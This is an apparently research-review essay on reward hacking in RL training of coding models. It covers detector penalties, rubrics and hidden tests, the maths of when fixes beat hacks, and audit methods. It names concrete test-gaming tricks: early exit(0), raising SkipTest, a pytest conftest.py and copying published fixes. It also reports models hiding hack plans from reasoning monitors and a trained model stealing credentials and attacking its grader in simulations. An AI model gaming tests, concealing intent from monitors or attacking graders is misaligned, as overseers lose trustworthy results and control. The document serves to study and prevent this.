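Length penalties and speed bonuses separate fixes from hacks only by accident, but developers can also add reward terms designed to separate them. The proof by Moya and colleagues suggests that such terms should use information from outside the training record, and four kinds of term do so.

| Term | What it reads | What it adds to the reward | Hacks it misses |
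|---|---|---|---|
| Hack detector | Code, file changes or the model's internal activations | A deduction for flagged responses | Hacks unlike those it was built to find |
| Preference or quality score | The text of the program | Credit for code that looks good | Tidy hacks |
| Rubric | The response, checked against written criteria | The share of criteria met | Hacks that no criterion covers, or that satisfy only its wording |
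| Extra hidden tests | The program's results on further inputs | A further condition for earning the reward | Attacks on the grader and copied solutions |

### How many hacks a detector must catch

Suppose a passing response earns 1, minus a penalty c if a detector flags it as a hack. The detector flags a fraction d of passing hacks and, by mistake, a fraction f of passing honest attempts. If hack attempts pass at rate rH and honest attempts at rate rG, their average rewards are rH(1 − dc) and rG(1 − fc). Fixes gain on hacks when

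rG(1 − fc) > rH(1 − dc)

On a hard problem, hacks might pass 95% of the time and honest attempts 30%. With a penalty of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest attempt earns 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 on average. A hack earns 0.95 × (1 − d) on average, where d is the fraction of hacks the detector catches, so it earns less than an honest attempt only if d is above about 69%. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

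| Setting | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Penalty 1, honest pass rate 30%, false alarms 2% | 69% |
| Penalty of 2 | 35% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | Impossible |
| Honest pass rate of 10% | 90% |
| Honest pass rate of 60% | 38% |
| False alarms of 20% | 75% |

In this example, any penalty below about 0.69 fails even with perfect detection, because a caught hack still earns more reward than an honest attempt does on average. False alarms matter much less than misses, because they lower an honest attempt's reward only when it passes. But this assumes false alarms are spread evenly. If a detector always flags one style of genuine fix, such as programs that include their own tests, the policy will learn to avoid that style.

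If the tests are wrong and honest attempts never pass, the penalty must exceed 1/d to make hacking worse than failing, so a penalty of 1 is never enough. If the detector also penalizes failed hack attempts, the condition becomes c(d − f) > rH − rG, and the required detection rate in the first row falls to 67%. Like the pass-rate formula, both conditions assume that the network treats each approach as a unit.

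### Missed hacks tie with fixes

A hack that the detector misses earns 1, the same as a fix, so missed hacks and fixes are still tied. In a group of two fixes, four caught hacks and two missed hacks, a penalty of 1 gives each fix and each missed hack an advantage of +1, and each caught hack an advantage of −1. Without the detector, all eight responses would have earned 1 and the group would have produced no update. The detector lowers the hack share of the rewarded responses from 75% to 50%, but it also causes an update that reinforces the missed hacks.

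The harm from missed hacks depends on whether the misses follow a pattern. If the detector catches every kind of hack 90% of the time, a hack attempt receives an average reward of about 0.095, compared with 0.294 for an honest attempt. Now suppose 90% of hacks edit the test file and are always caught, while 10% special-case the inputs and are never caught. The overall detection rate is still 90%, but special-casing receives an average reward of 0.95 and becomes more common. Once it makes up more than 31% of hack attempts, the detection rate falls below the required 69%.

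*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares real detectors of reward hacking with artificial ones, made by randomly flipping correct labels until they were 90% or 70% accurate. The artificial detectors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving coding ability. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

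If a detector consistently misses some kinds of hacks, training against it tends to move the policy towards those hacks. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector based on word statistics scored 339 of 344 hacks as probably honest after 240 steps of training against it. Penalizing a model's written reasoning may also lead the model to stop mentioning its hacks but continue to hack.

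### Penalizing a flagged response or dropping it

The training software can drop a flagged response from the batch (also called screening) instead of penalizing it. The response then affects neither the group's average nor the update. The table compares penalizing and dropping for a group of one fix, three hacks and four failures, where the detector catches two of the hacks.

| Treatment of caught hacks | Fix | Missed hack | Each caught hack | Each failure | All three hacks together |
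|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +3.00 |
| Dropped | +1.41 | +1.41 | none | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

Dropping removes the reward for a caught hack but doesn't discourage it. For a detector that flags only passing responses, the pass-rate formula gives a separate condition for dropping, which is a calculation and not a published result:

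rG(1 − f) / (1 − rG) > rH(1 − d) / (1 − rH)

Each side is the ratio of rewarded passes to failures for one approach. With the numbers from the first example, the detector must catch about 98% of hacks, compared with 69% for a penalty of 1. If a hack always passes, no failures count against it, so dropping detected hacks can't make it less common unless the detector catches every instance.

If the detector flags a program by mistake, dropping it only wastes a sample, while penalizing it teaches the policy to avoid what may have been a genuine fix. Dropping also gives the policy less information about what the detector flags. But if the detector flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses can dominate the remaining samples.

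### Two rounds of experiments with an overwritable test

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* follows a benchmark that the same researchers published in December 2025. For the benchmark, they trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, in the environment where a response can replace the real tests by defining its own `run_tests()`. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of responses, or about once every four training steps. With no intervention, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked in about 79% of evaluation responses.

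The researchers ran each intervention three times and set the penalty equal to the reward for passing. When the detector had perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking near zero, and dropping flagged responses from the batch kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that were better at coding than models trained with the loophole closed. With dropping, however, attempts to overwrite the tests kept growing. The labels counted a response as a hack only if its program failed the real tests, so correct programs that also overwrote the tests stayed in the batch.

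The imperfect detectors had mixed results:

- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, prevented hacking in all three penalty runs. With dropping, one run learned to hack.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks but had an overall accuracy of only about 50% during training. It gave some protection as a penalty, but two of the three runs with dropping learned to hack.
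- Perfect labels with 10% of them flipped let one of the three penalty runs learn to hack, and hacking averaged 15% across the three.

The last result shows why a penalty can fail on part of a dataset. With 90% detection, 10% false alarms and a hack that always passes, the condition for favouring fixes is met only on problems where honest attempts pass more than 11% of the time. The model solved the problem in about 20% of attempts on average, so it probably fell below that level on many problems. As a related cause, the researchers point out that a hack earned 0.8 points on average and a wrong answer in valid format earned 0.5, so the update still favoured hacking over failing. They calculated that raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would reduce the hack's average to −0.1.

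Less accurate detectors hurt coding ability more. At the same detector accuracy, dropping flagged solutions left final performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalizing them did. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards, gave incomplete protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

Three runs per setting are few, and the follow-up study, which used ten runs of 400 steps, was less encouraging. Most runs still learned to hack when the penalty came from a judge or from a probe trained on data from other tasks. A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did suppress hacking. The December probe was also trained on such hacks, which may explain its success. Developers can train this kind of probe only after they have found the hack, but they usually want a detector for hacks they may not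 have found.

The follow-up also tested how much each design choice mattered:

- Judges with similar accuracy before training differed afterwards. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the most capable judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.
- Light penalties, and penalties from detectors that rarely flagged anything, didn't reduce hacking at all. This is what the condition predicts for a small c or d.
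- Heavy penalties could stop the model from solving problems. When the penalty was proportional to the detector's score, with a maximum of twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.
- Easier problems helped. All unmonitored runs learned to hack on a dataset where the model initially solved 20% of attempts, but only 60% did on one where it solved 49%.

The condition gives one reason for the last result. With the other numbers as in the first example, raising rG from 20% to 49% lowers the required detection rate from about 79% to 49%. Even so, the researchers conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

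### Where penalties worked

Jiang and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads the internal activations of Qwen3-8B as it writes code. They trained it on attempted hacks, including ones that failed the tests. When they trained detectors only on hacks that had passed, most rated attempted hacks as less hack-like than honest work on the same problem, and so would leave failed hacks unpunished.

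They then subtracted the detector's score, multiplied by a weight, from the test reward. These are the results on held-out problems from one of their settings, with 16 runs for each penalty:

| Penalty weight | Hacks among passing responses | Honest passes among all responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect because a caught hack still earned about half the reward, well above a failure. In six runs that continued to step 360 with a weight of 1, the hack share fell to zero and honest passes more than tripled. Jiang and colleagues collected the detector's training data with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so hacks that a model discovers without such a prompt may be harder to detect.

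Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties in Countdown-Code, where every hack changes a file, so a simple comparison can detect all of them. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the roughly 190 bad examples, and deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a passing hack. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept improving at the real puzzles.

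Under the smallest penalty, a hack still earned 0.75. With perfect detection and a hack that always passes, fixes gain only if honest attempts pass more than 75% of the time. That level was achievable, since the model solved about 78% of puzzles when the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data instead, the best result of any method they tried. In groups where every response passes, dividing by the standard deviation also gives a small penalty the same effect as a large one.

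The researchers also tried changing the prompt, with worse results. A strict instruction not to touch the tests suppressed hacking but reduced correct solutions to zero, and a milder one left them near 40%. With inoculation prompting, models hacked almost every time during training and almost never after the instruction was removed, but correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. Increasing the penalty also reduced the hack share on ordinary coding problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

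With detector penalties, hacking fell sharply and honest solutions became more common in these results, but in other runs the detector looked accurate before training and failed during it. A partly effective penalty also makes the remaining hacks harder to find, because the detector misses them, so an audit of the trained model needs correctness labels from another source. The two sets of results differ mainly in the information available to the detector. Jiang and colleagues had more than 26,000 labelled hacks in their training data, and Khalifa and colleagues had a complete definition of hacking. A developer with neither should expect results closer to those of the follow-up study.

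### Preference and code-quality scores

A preference model predicts which of several responses a person or another model would prefer. A code-quality score rates properties such as readability and may come from a language model or a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. The main advantage of these scores is that nobody has to list the possible hacks. A capable language model can detect that `return year in (2024, 2000)` isn't a calendar rule even if its instructions never mention special-casing.

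Most quality scores don't measure whether a solution is a genuine fix or a hack. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses Pylint, a static analyser that checks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables. Such a checker might flag the early exit because it never uses its argument `year`. The special-cased solution uses its argument and is short and tidy, so it could easily score as well as the genuine fix.

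The weight given to the quality score also matters. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives 0.2 of the reward to format, 0.3 to the share of tests passed and 0.5 to quality. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a well-written program that fails every test can receive 0.7, while a correct program with a quality score of 0.3 receives 0.65. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using preference scores only for secondary goals and, where possible, only for responses that pass. This prevents well-written programs that fail from receiving more reward than correct ones, but solutions that hack the tests can still receive the bonus because they pass.

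Policies also learn to raise the scores without improving the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving the quality of generated code. The methods included fixes that satisfied an analyser but not human reviewers, and reinforcement learning that led models to write trivial code, which gives an analyser little to flag. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no report of the effect on correctness.

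Kadam also compared methods using equal compute. The baseline sampled several programs and kept the one that ranked best. Repeatedly revising code in response to an analyser beat this baseline only on the analyser's count of problems, and a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. These results concern readability, speed and security, not test hacks. They show that a better quality score can be poor evidence of better code, and a score used to separate fixes from hacks would face the same optimisation pressure.

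### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria, and a language model checks each one. Developers can include a criterion such as "does not tailor the program to the test inputs" and see which criteria a response failed.

A rubric that averages its criteria can still favour the hack. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria and one forbids tailoring code to the tests. A hack that meets the other nine scores 0.9, while a genuine fix that fails two style criteria scores 0.8. Making the tailoring criterion a veto, so that any response failing it scores zero, would avoid this. The veto would then be a hack detector, so the detection condition applies to it.

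Most evidence on how policies exploit rubrics comes from outside coding. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. A weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) supplied the reward, and three frontier models checked the grading. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how often all three models rejected credit that the policy had just begun to earn for a criterion.

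The rejected share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both graders made much the same types of error, such as giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion. The stronger grader therefore made exploitation much less common but didn't end it.

A better grader also couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A coding rubric that forbids editing the tests but doesn't mention early exits would have a similar gap.

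*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces much of this exploitation to ambiguous or incomplete wording. A completeness criterion, for example, can reward long answers with little substance. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the policy never trains twice against the same rubric. This may be risky when the rubric is meant to prevent test hacks, because if only one criterion forbids them, hacks and fixes again earn the same reward whenever that criterion is left out.

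### Extra hidden tests

Adding hidden tests to the reward works like a penalty of 1, because a program that fails any of them loses the whole reward. Hidden tests can catch a very high share of hard-coded answers, as they did in Wu and colleagues' X-Coder responses. They also reward correctness directly and require no judgement about intent.

But hidden tests also lower rG, because honest programs with bugs fail them. Under the stronger penalties that Jiang and colleagues used, 27 to 32% of responses were honest passes, but only 16 to 17% of all responses were honest passes that also passed 12 hidden tests. If hidden tests cut rG from 30% to 16.5% in the first example, they would have to stop about 83% of hacks for fixes to gain.

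The hidden tests have to differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests that checked features one at a time, and held back tests that combined them. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. A developer who adds such tests to the reward can no longer use them to check the result, because the policy will have trained on them.

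Early exits and copied solutions can both pass any number of extra tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that were asked to repair a code repository and instead downloaded the published fix. Such a patch may be correct, so neither hidden tests nor a detector that reads only the final code can distinguish it from the agent's own work. Detecting the copying requires a record of the agent's actions, including the files it downloaded.

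## How to find out which passing solutions training is reinforcing

A rising reward curve shows that the policy passes more often, but not whether the extra passes are fixes or hacks. Moya and colleagues scored a single bandit run against different answer keys. Correctness rose with the reward under a key that marked every passing response as correct, but eventually fell under a key that marked one group of passing responses as hacks. Training did not use the keys, so the policy, rewards and updates were identical in both cases.

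Training software records much more than the reward, including every response, its probability and its gradient. Moya and colleagues prove that this extra data doesn't solve the problem unless someone adds knowledge about which responses are correct.

### Three limits of the training record

Suppose a policy writes program A 50% of the time, program B 30% of the time and failing programs otherwise. A and B both pass the tests. There might be no hacks, or one of the two programs might be a hack:

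| | Both correct | Only A correct | Only B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Fix | Fix | Hack |
| Program B | Fix | Hack | Fix |

With the same random choices, the policy samples the same programs in all three cases, the tests return the same rewards and the updates are the same, so the training records are identical. Three limits follow.

A monitor that uses only the record can't reliably determine whether there are any hacks. Its output is the same when both programs are correct as when only A is, so it either raises a false alarm in the first case or misses the hack in the second. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the monitor's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate.

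The monitor also can't reliably identify the hack, even if we tell it that there is one. If it picks B as the hack, it is right when only A is correct and wrong when only B is correct. Any such monitor will, in at least one case, mislabel a given passing response at least half the time.

The third limit, mentioned earlier for the KL penalty, is that no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing fixes. Suppose a correction raises A from 50% to 55% and lowers B from 30% to 25%. This makes hacks rarer and fixes more common if only A is correct, but does the opposite if only B is correct.

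Moya and colleagues also show that a penalty for departing from a reference policy can undo progress. In an illustrative case, if a policy always passes and writes the fix 80% of the time, but the reference policy writes it 50% of the time, the penalty moves the policy back towards writing hacks half the time.

They also tested a penalty on steep reward gradients in a bandit, at several strengths. At the highest strength, the penalty sometimes reduced hacks without losing fixes under the original answer key, but never did so when they swapped the labels. At a low strength, it succeeded more than half the time under the swapped key and never under the original. The penalty's strength affected which answer key it worked under, and there is no way to tell from the training record which key is right.

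#### What the proofs assume

Above all, the proofs assume that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the test results. A person who reads `return year in (2024, 2000)` in the record can tell that it is a hack because they know how leap years work. A monitor that flags every call to `os._exit` likewise relies on its developer's belief that such calls are illegitimate.

The limits therefore apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the right answers are, so a particular monitor can still work well on a particular task. The comparison keeps the tests, prompts, starting policy and training procedure fixed. Moya and colleagues assume that the tests accept every correct program, but the limits hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible answer keys.

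To learn which passing responses are hacks, developers therefore need information from outside the test reward.

### Held-out tests

Held-out tests are the easiest source of information beyond the reward. A program that passes the tests used for the reward but fails held-out tests for the same task is wrong.

In EVILGENIE, Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with other ways of detecting hacks. On the 145 unambiguous problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, and only two of them were hacks. Another nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task. On those, the three agents produced five such submissions, all of them hacks. Overall, seven of the 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one were hacks.

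Held-out tests also missed some hacks. Of the 11 hacks in the study's tables that passed the visible tests, four also passed the held-out tests. In one, Gemini had edited the test script, but its program was correct. The other three were heuristic programs by Claude Code, which passed because the original test suite had poor coverage. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little when a language model is already judging the code.

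That conclusion may not apply to larger programs. SpecBench (Zhao and colleagues) has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000, and its held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

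In the most extreme example, an agent asked to write a C compiler built a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier candidate from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The run used a search procedure rather than reinforcement learning, and the procedure chose the table because it selected candidates by their visible score. A test reward would favour the table for the same reason.

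Zhao and colleagues call this gap the reward hacking gap, but it doesn't measure the number of hacks. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, agents had written features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Showing agents some tests that combined features reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the agents' limited ability.

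#### When honest bugs count as hacks

Weak tests cause the same error during training. In EleutherAI's runs, much of the gap between the exploitable and secure graders came from honest but buggy programs. In its fine-tuning experiments, Qwen 3 4B had a high success rate on the exploit type called "inadequate test coverage" because its honest programs often failed on edge cases.

Honest bugs can also hide a change in what training reinforces. Suppose that early in training, 6% of responses are honest programs whose bugs the weak tests miss, and 2% are deliberate hacks that pass those tests. Later, the model makes fewer mistakes but hacks more, so the figures are 2% and 6%. The two graders' pass rates differ by 8 percentage points both times, even though deliberate hacking has tripled.

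Moya and colleagues count both kinds of response as hacks, which makes sense if the question is whether the code is correct. To find out whether the policy is learning to exploit the grader, you have to tell the two kinds apart, and a failed held-out test alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Model judges

A language model can read a solution's code and assess how it works. Gabor and colleagues gave language model judges the problem statement and the final program, but not the tests. Across 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed no hacks on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on those problems. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. The tests were incorrect in both missed cases, so code written to match them may have looked like an honest mistake.

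The evidence for judges is weaker than these results suggest. The tables show only four hacks on the unambiguous problems, and catching all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%. Two of the four also failed the visible tests, so they wouldn't have earned a pass/fail reward. People fully reviewed only the submissions that a judge or another check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest.

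Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found much weaker hack detection. They built 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them free of hacks, and tested whether six recent models could identify the ones that contained a hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several together.

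These percentages are macro F1 scores, which average an accuracy measure for hacks with one for honest transcripts, so they aren't the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on this set. A judge that never raised a false alarm could score 45% while catching only about one hack in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this, raising no false alarms but catching very few hacks.

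Gabor and colleagues used short contest programs with fairly obvious hacks, while Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write conversations averaging 26 turns and told it to make the hacks hard to spot. Their 54 categories include manipulated timeouts and padded comments as well as rigged tests. Judges were much better at naming the type of hack when it involved tests than when it involved leaked information or misuse of tools. The judges also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did.

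The short programs are probably closer to single-response training with pass/fail coding rewards, and the long conversations are probably closer to agent training. The long transcripts are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so judges may score higher on ordinary runs. But the judges named hacks less accurately when a larger share of the transcripts contained them, so a judge that reads whole groups may do worst when a policy is already hacking most of the time.

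Agreement between judges isn't good evidence of accuracy. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. Those 25 cases came from a targeted check of disagreements, so they don't give an unbiased error rate.

False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, and its judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the judge would flag about 15 of the 18 hacks and about 35 honest runs, so less than a third of its flags would be correct.

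### Edited files and planted tasks

Software can check for edited tests by comparing files before and after a run. That is enough in Countdown-Code, where every hack changes a file. In EVILGENIE, however, 13 of the 14 hacks across all three agents hard-coded answers and left the test files alone. The file check caught only the remaining hack, in which Gemini edited the tests. It also flagged five runs in which Gemini deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up.

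Developers can also add tasks that only a hack can pass, as Zhong and colleagues did in ImpossibleBench. A pass is then strong evidence of hacking, and nobody has to judge the code. Rewarding passes on these tasks during training would reinforce every successful hack, so the tasks should be used only for measurement.

A low hack rate on impossible tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5, given a full set of tools, hacked about 0% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but Codex with GPT-5 hacked four of their nine ambiguous problems. They suggest that a model may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. EleutherAI proposed a related method, adding easily hackable problems to an evaluation set as an early warning, but left open how well it works.

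| Method | Result in EVILGENIE | Main source of false alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Caught 7 of 11 hacks that passed the visible tests | Honest bugs and slow programs | Attacks on the grader, correct code with edited tests |
| GPT-5 as judge | Caught all 4 hacks on clear problems and 5 of 7 on ambiguous ones | Unusual but legitimate code | Hacks that look like honest mistakes |
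| File check | Caught 1 of 14 hacks | Harmless edits and deletions | Hard-coded answers |
| Impossible tasks | Not used | Broken tests, programs that happen to satisfy contradictory tests | Hacks used only on solvable tasks |

### Estimating the hack share during training

The methods can be combined by having people review a random sample of passing responses and using the results to correct a judge. If a judge catches a fraction d of hacks and wrongly flags a fraction f of fixes, and it flags a fraction F of all passing responses, the estimated hack share is

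(F − f) / (d − f)

If a judge with METR's error rates flags 10% of passing responses, the estimated hack share is about 7%. The reviewers need to recheck the error rates as training continues. If the policy shifts to hacks that the judge catches only 40% of the time, an estimate made with the old error rates would be 9% when the true hack share is 20%.

Weighting each reviewed response by its advantage shows what the update reinforces better than the hack share does, because passing responses have different advantages. Suppose one group of eight contains seven fixes and a failure, and another contains one hack and seven failures. The hack is one of the eight passes, or 12.5%. But each fix has an advantage of 0.38 and the hack has an advantage of 2.65, so the hack receives half of the total positive advantage.

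### Using audits to correct the update

Moya and colleagues use correctness labels to change the training itself. An audit reveals whether one passing response is really correct, which rules out every answer key that disagrees. Their method, projected audit correction, adds four steps to each GRPO update:

1. Audit each passing response with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
2. Use the audited hacks to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the total probability of hacks. With one audit in four, each hack found counts four times to make up for those that went unaudited.
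3. Estimate g, the direction that most quickly raises the pass rate, and remove the part of h that points along it. This leaves h − (g·h / ‖g‖²)g.
4. Move the policy in the opposite direction to the result, in addition to the usual GRPO step.

Fixes and hacks share parameters, so moving directly against h could make both less likely. Removing the part of the correction along g prevents it from changing the pass rate, at least for a very small step with exact gradients. So if the correction lowers the probability of a hack by 2 percentage points, it raises the probability of a fix by 2 points. Hacks become less likely overall only if the correction outweighs any push towards them from the test reward.

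They tested this on the digit-replacement task where ordinary GRPO had reduced correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table shows averages over five runs and includes a simpler version that moves directly against h.

| Passing responses audited | Correct with the projected correction | Hacks with the projected correction | Correct with the simpler correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% |
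| Half | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of passing responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The simpler correction, without the projection, ended slightly higher at every audit rate. But the projection helped earlier in training. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

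Auditing is easier in this toy task than it would be for real code. A program can calculate the right answer exactly, so the audits contain no errors. Almost any hack can work by copying the hint, so evidence from one audited hack applies to the others. The audits were also random, so any passing response could be audited. In bandit experiments that permanently exempted some responses from audits, hacks remained common when audit coverage was too low.

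Hacks also made up 56% of passing responses before GRPO, so about half of the early audits found one. If hacks made up 1% of passes, 72 audits would find fewer than one on average, and the correction would have almost no detected hacks to use until hacking had already spread.

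## What developers' reports say happened in their own training

Companies that train coding models have described test hacks from their own training runs in research papers, blog posts and system cards, which are the safety reports they publish with new models. Some describe what a model did during reinforcement learning. Others report tests of a finished model, which show how often it attempts hacks but not which rewards led it to do so.

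### Two hacks that spread at OpenAI

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a frontier reasoning model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model edited code until the unit tests passed, and GPT-4o, an older model, checked its reasoning and actions for hacks.

The model came to use two hacks systematically, across the training tasks and not just on a few. In one, the early exit from the leap-year example, its code called `exit(0)`, which ended the process with a success code before all the tests had run. In the other, its code raised `SkipTest`, an exception that makes the test framework skip a test instead of failing it. Neither hack depends on what the program is supposed to do.

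The monitor also caught hacks that depended on a weakness in a particular task. The model wrote stubs for functions that the tests barely checked, extracted expected values from the test file, and decompiled a reference solution it found in the environment. The hacks that spread needed only the test runner, which the tasks shared. This matches what Li and colleagues found in their small transformer, where the wrong answer accepted on every problem gained the most. But an early exit is also simpler and more reliable than decompiling a file, and a production run can't separate the two explanations.

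OpenAI patched the environments as it found new hacks. Baker and colleagues found that penalizing the model for planning hacks in its written reasoning could lead it to hide its intentions and keep hacking. Futurism quotes the researchers as saying that more capable reasoning models had become "increasingly adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks".

### Hacks that Anthropic introduced on purpose

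MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. They taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by putting hints in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the hacks worked there.

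The hacks were an early exit, an object whose equality check always returns true, and a `conftest.py` file that makes pytest report success. When hacking became common during reinforcement learning, the model's results on tests for sabotage and deception worsened sharply. However, Golechha and colleagues saw such wider effects only in some cases.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried three measures against this wider misbehaviour, and all three worked to some degree. Only preventing the model from hacking changed which solutions training reinforced. The other two, a broader range of safety training and inoculation prompting, which permits hacking in the training prompt, left the hacking in place. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models told firmly not to hack were more likely to do both. A prompt that forbids hacking doesn't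 change the test reward, so a model that hacks anyway is rewarded for disobeying an instruction.

The study is good evidence about what happens once hacks dominate, but weak evidence about how often they would come to dominate without help, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge of the hacks and the environments where the hacks worked. The documents and hints may have led the model to sample hacks often enough for them to be reinforced, when it would otherwise almost never have sampled them. The bad examples in Countdown-Code had the same effect.

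### Eighty hackable environments

In a larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) further trained an early training snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider the run a plausible proxy for ordinary training by a developer who put little effort into preventing hacks.

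Hacker-Opus learned to hack during training, and later took harmful actions in simulations when doing so would raise its score. In one simulation, based on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials for the computing cluster and tried to take control of the grader. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked anyway, after confirming that the target appeared to be real. The snapshot from before the hackable training never made an unauthorized attack in these simulations.

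Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when no grader was visible. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* notes that Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see. The researchers found no signs of self-preservation or of planning for rewards beyond the current task.

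Hacker-Opus seems to have learned to work out how a task is graded and then do whatever satisfies the grader, rather than relying on any single exploit. This approach can pass in most of the 80 environments, whereas a particular trick such as an early exit may work in only some. By the reasoning about universal hacks, reinforcement across tasks strengthens this approach most.

Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, found no general drive for reward in the two models they trained. Anthropic used a stronger model and trained it at large scale on production environments. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and nobody has published a run that varies them one at a time.

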